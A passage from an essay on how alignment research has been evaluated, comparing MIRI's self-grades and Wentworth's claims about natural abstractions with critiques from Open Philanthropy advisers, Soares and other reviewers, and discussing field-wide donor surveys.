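| Logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | Reasonable, but not very interesting |
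| Statistical patterns | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds little, and the proofs have gaps |
| Proofs about successors | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very well written, and an important milestone |

If these reviews count as "meh", bad and good, Soares gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 60%, 35% and 10%. His average Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the three possible outcomes, is 0.76. That is worse than the 0.67 he would have scored by giving each outcome a third. Three papers are too few to show much, and someone else might sort the reviews differently. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the second paper's results incorrect, and one reviewer said that the paper's errors made it impossible to establish those results.

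MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, a lukewarm review is very weak evidence against real progress. Suppose a reviewer is impressed 20% of the time when the progress is real, which is within the range of Soares's estimates, and 10% of the time when it isn't. Someone who starts 50% sure that the progress is real should drop to about 47% after a lukewarm review, but rise to 67% after an enthusiastic one.

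The prediction was also convenient for MIRI, because it gave donors a reason to discount bad reviews before anyone had written them. Dewey later argued that the outside reviewers had not simply failed to understand the papers. The reviewers had mostly described the papers' aims accurately and had praised one of the papers.

### The second grant

The next year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the amount it had earlier declined to give. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher, who was considered outstanding in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that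 a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presented the decision as a sign that Open Philanthropy now thought more highly of MIRI's technical output.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much more robust case for "a nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable. In 2017 Dewey estimated that this kind of research, even if it reached a high level of maturity, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He thought that training AI to reason in ways people approve of was more promising.

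MIRI's grade of 5 for logical uncertainty in 2016 is therefore fairly well supported as a grade for the mathematics. It doesn't measure whether the mathematics would help anyone build a safe AI, which most of the advisers still doubted.

In February 2019, when MIRI was keeping most of its research private, Open Philanthropy granted it another $2.65 million over two years. This time a committee made the decision.

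### Checking Wentworth's theorems

In December 2022 Wentworth reported that the theoretical side of his plan was going "considerably faster than expected". Three months later, Chan, Lang and Jenner published a detailed critique of his work on natural abstractions. Wentworth had often only sketched his proofs, and they wrote formal proofs of some of his results. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem, and Lang proved a generalized version of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classic result in statistics.

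The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. In a long enough line, information reaches the end only if each player passes it on almost perfectly. Wentworth thought this might explain why concepts such as temperature exist, since they would be the information that survives as influences spread through the world.

The theorems held up, but the critics thought they supported less than Wentworth had claimed. Several key claims had no theoretical support, and the results didn't cover how a mind would represent an abstraction. After more than three years of work, no one had run a major experimental test.

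Wentworth basically agreed that the support was missing and said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of the claims. He had assumed that whatever information survives over long distances would fit into a few numbers, as it does for a gas. But the theorem would also hold if every player in a game of telephone passed on a 400-page book without a mistake, and the surviving information would then fill 400 pages. He still defended working with informal sketches when nobody yet knows the right formal definitions.

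### Soares as a reviewer

Soares, whose own papers had been assessed in the 2016 review, examined the same theorems. He asked Wentworth questions for much of a journey they shared, which airline mishaps stretched to about 36 hours. Soon after the critique was published, he published his own review, which called Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

One of Soares's examples was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because markets will pass up certain gains. If Alice would lose $1 and Bob would gain $3 in one deal, and the reverse in a second, Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, although each would have gained $2 by taking both. Soares objected that if Alice and Bob were smart enough, they would accept both deals and settle up between themselves. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

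A more serious objection was that one of the main theorems applied only to infinitely many variables. Wentworth wanted it to explain concepts such as "window", but there are only finitely many windows. In the whispering game, a theorem about an infinite line of players is little help in working out what the tenth player knows. If each player garbles the message 1% of the time, nothing survives an infinite line, but after ten players the message is still intact about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

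Soares also found a gap in how Wentworth used the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which describes the probability distributions that allow a short summary of the data. For example, if you flip a coin of unknown bias many times, the number of heads and the number of flips together contain all the information in the data about the bias. Wentworth had thought the theorem applied whenever the hidden quantity, here the bias, consisted of only a few numbers. But the theorem also assumes that a short summary exists, which having few hidden numbers doesn't guarantee. In the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, a single hidden number sets the location of the peak, yet no short summary keeps all the information in the data about that number. The theorem therefore couldn't answer Soares's question of why short summaries are so common in the world. Wentworth called this "a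 great big gap", admitted that he had been overlooking it and thanked Soares.

On balance, Soares was still enthusiastic about Wentworth's research directions. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions, and that it is easier to learn not to read too much into a theorem than to acquire good intuitions.

Wentworth's own report in December 2022 had missed the problem with finite systems, which he solved with natural latents by the end of 2023.

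### Comments on the 2025 update

The reviews of 2023 were about particular theorems, while the comments under Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) were more about how much was left to do. One reader recalled Wentworth's estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track, and thought their progress looked small for people who believed they were that close. The reader also accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory instead of first studying many particular words and concepts, but admitted to not having followed the research closely since the summer of 2024.

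A second reader also doubted that Wentworth was close to a theory of abstraction, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much as he had to our understanding of concepts. This reader compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on very many separate ideas. The first reader strongly disagreed with the number and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on alignment philosophy. The second said he was very likely in the top ten for understanding alignment.

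Other comments were about specific parts of the plan:

- **Learning:** Wentworth thinks alignment theory probably needs singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Timaeus uses. One reader objected that its basic form describes an ideal learner that compares every possible setting of a network, while real training only explores nearby ones. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless separately, real training will practically never find it.
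- **Diagrams:** One reader suggested that engineers draw boxes joined by wires because people can't follow anything more complicated. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would have a zillion arrows.
- **Changing an AI's goal:** One reader doubted that any small edit could give a mind a new long-term goal. Another replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, so planning must be fairly separate from goals. The first reader accepted this for ten minutes of work, but asked what small change to a person's brain would make them spend 50 years alone on an island working on one maths problem. They would need curiosity to solve it, but curiosity would also make them ask why they were bothering.

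The last objection matters most for the plan, because it would apply even if Wentworth solved abstraction completely.

### Surveys of the whole field

From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organizations for donors. He read much of what each group had published, commented on individual papers, and compared the output with the group's budget and reserves. His reviews gave donors a rough idea of what their money bought, but they couldn't account for private research. For example, someone using his method on MIRI after 2018 would have seen a budget of several million dollars but only a small part of the work.

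The shallow reviews of technical AI safety, which began in 2023, cover far more projects in less depth. A typical entry explains how the research is supposed to help, names some of the people involved, estimates how many work on it and lists the year's publications, often with links to criticism. For the 2024 edition, the compilers used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry, about a hundredth of the time Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda.

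Neither series routinely checks what a group had promised the year before. The entry on natural abstraction, for example, lists the new papers but doesn't mention that Wentworth expected working algorithms in 2022. Adding one line to each entry with last year's main goal and its result would take the compilers little extra time, at least for groups that publish their goals.

### Why the grades differ

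| Work | Author's grade | Outside grade |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI on logical uncertainty, 2015 | 5 out of 5 | "Technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" |
| Logical induction, 2016 | 5 out of 5 | One very positive review, but advisers doubted its value |
| Wentworth's theory to 2022 | Faster than expected | Correct theorems that supported too little |
| Natural latents to 2025 | A "major foothold" | Interesting, but a small part of the problem |

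Secrecy explains some of the gap for MIRI, because most of the reviewers in 2016 couldn't see logical induction, its best result. But they could read the two papers behind the 2015 grade, and everything Wentworth's critics examined was public.

Different standards explain more of the disagreement between MIRI and Open Philanthropy. MIRI graded the size of its largest technical result in each area, while Open Philanthropy also asked whether such results would make AI safer. Soares thought they disagreed mainly about how hard it is to align a very capable AI without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and about whether basic research can change what kind of AI people build first. Reviewers couldn't settle either question by checking a proof. But Open Philanthropy also judged that MIRI had made limited progress on its own agenda, so different standards can't fully explain the disagreement.

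Rivalry probably doesn't explain much of the outsiders' criticism, though reviewers might mark down work that competes with their own. One adviser did say that good research in this area should look more like fixing overconfidence in existing learning algorithms. But Christiano had his own approach to alignment and still tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Soares had tried to build a theory like Wentworth's himself and hoped that Wentworth would get further.

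The evidence is mixed on whether the critics were harsh because they hadn't spent enough time. If they were, those who spent longest should have been kinder. Christiano fits this pattern, as he had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers. But Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours, and Soares found more problems the longer he looked.

Dewey gave one good reason not to treat a lack of outside enthusiasm as decisive. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously. Yet it had won far fewer supporters among philosophers than he would have expected for work that good, which he blamed on social factors and poor communication. He didn't apply this explanation to the rest of MIRI's agenda, because he knew of no similar group of experts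 who had studied it closely and been impressed.

Outside reviewers can also compare groups, which no self-grade can do. MIRI's 5 means the year went very well by MIRI's standards, but a donor can't tell from it whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Donors need comparisons like the one made by one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. In modest praise, the adviser wrote that the paper on proofs about successors seemed about as promising as the other safety research they had seen proposed.
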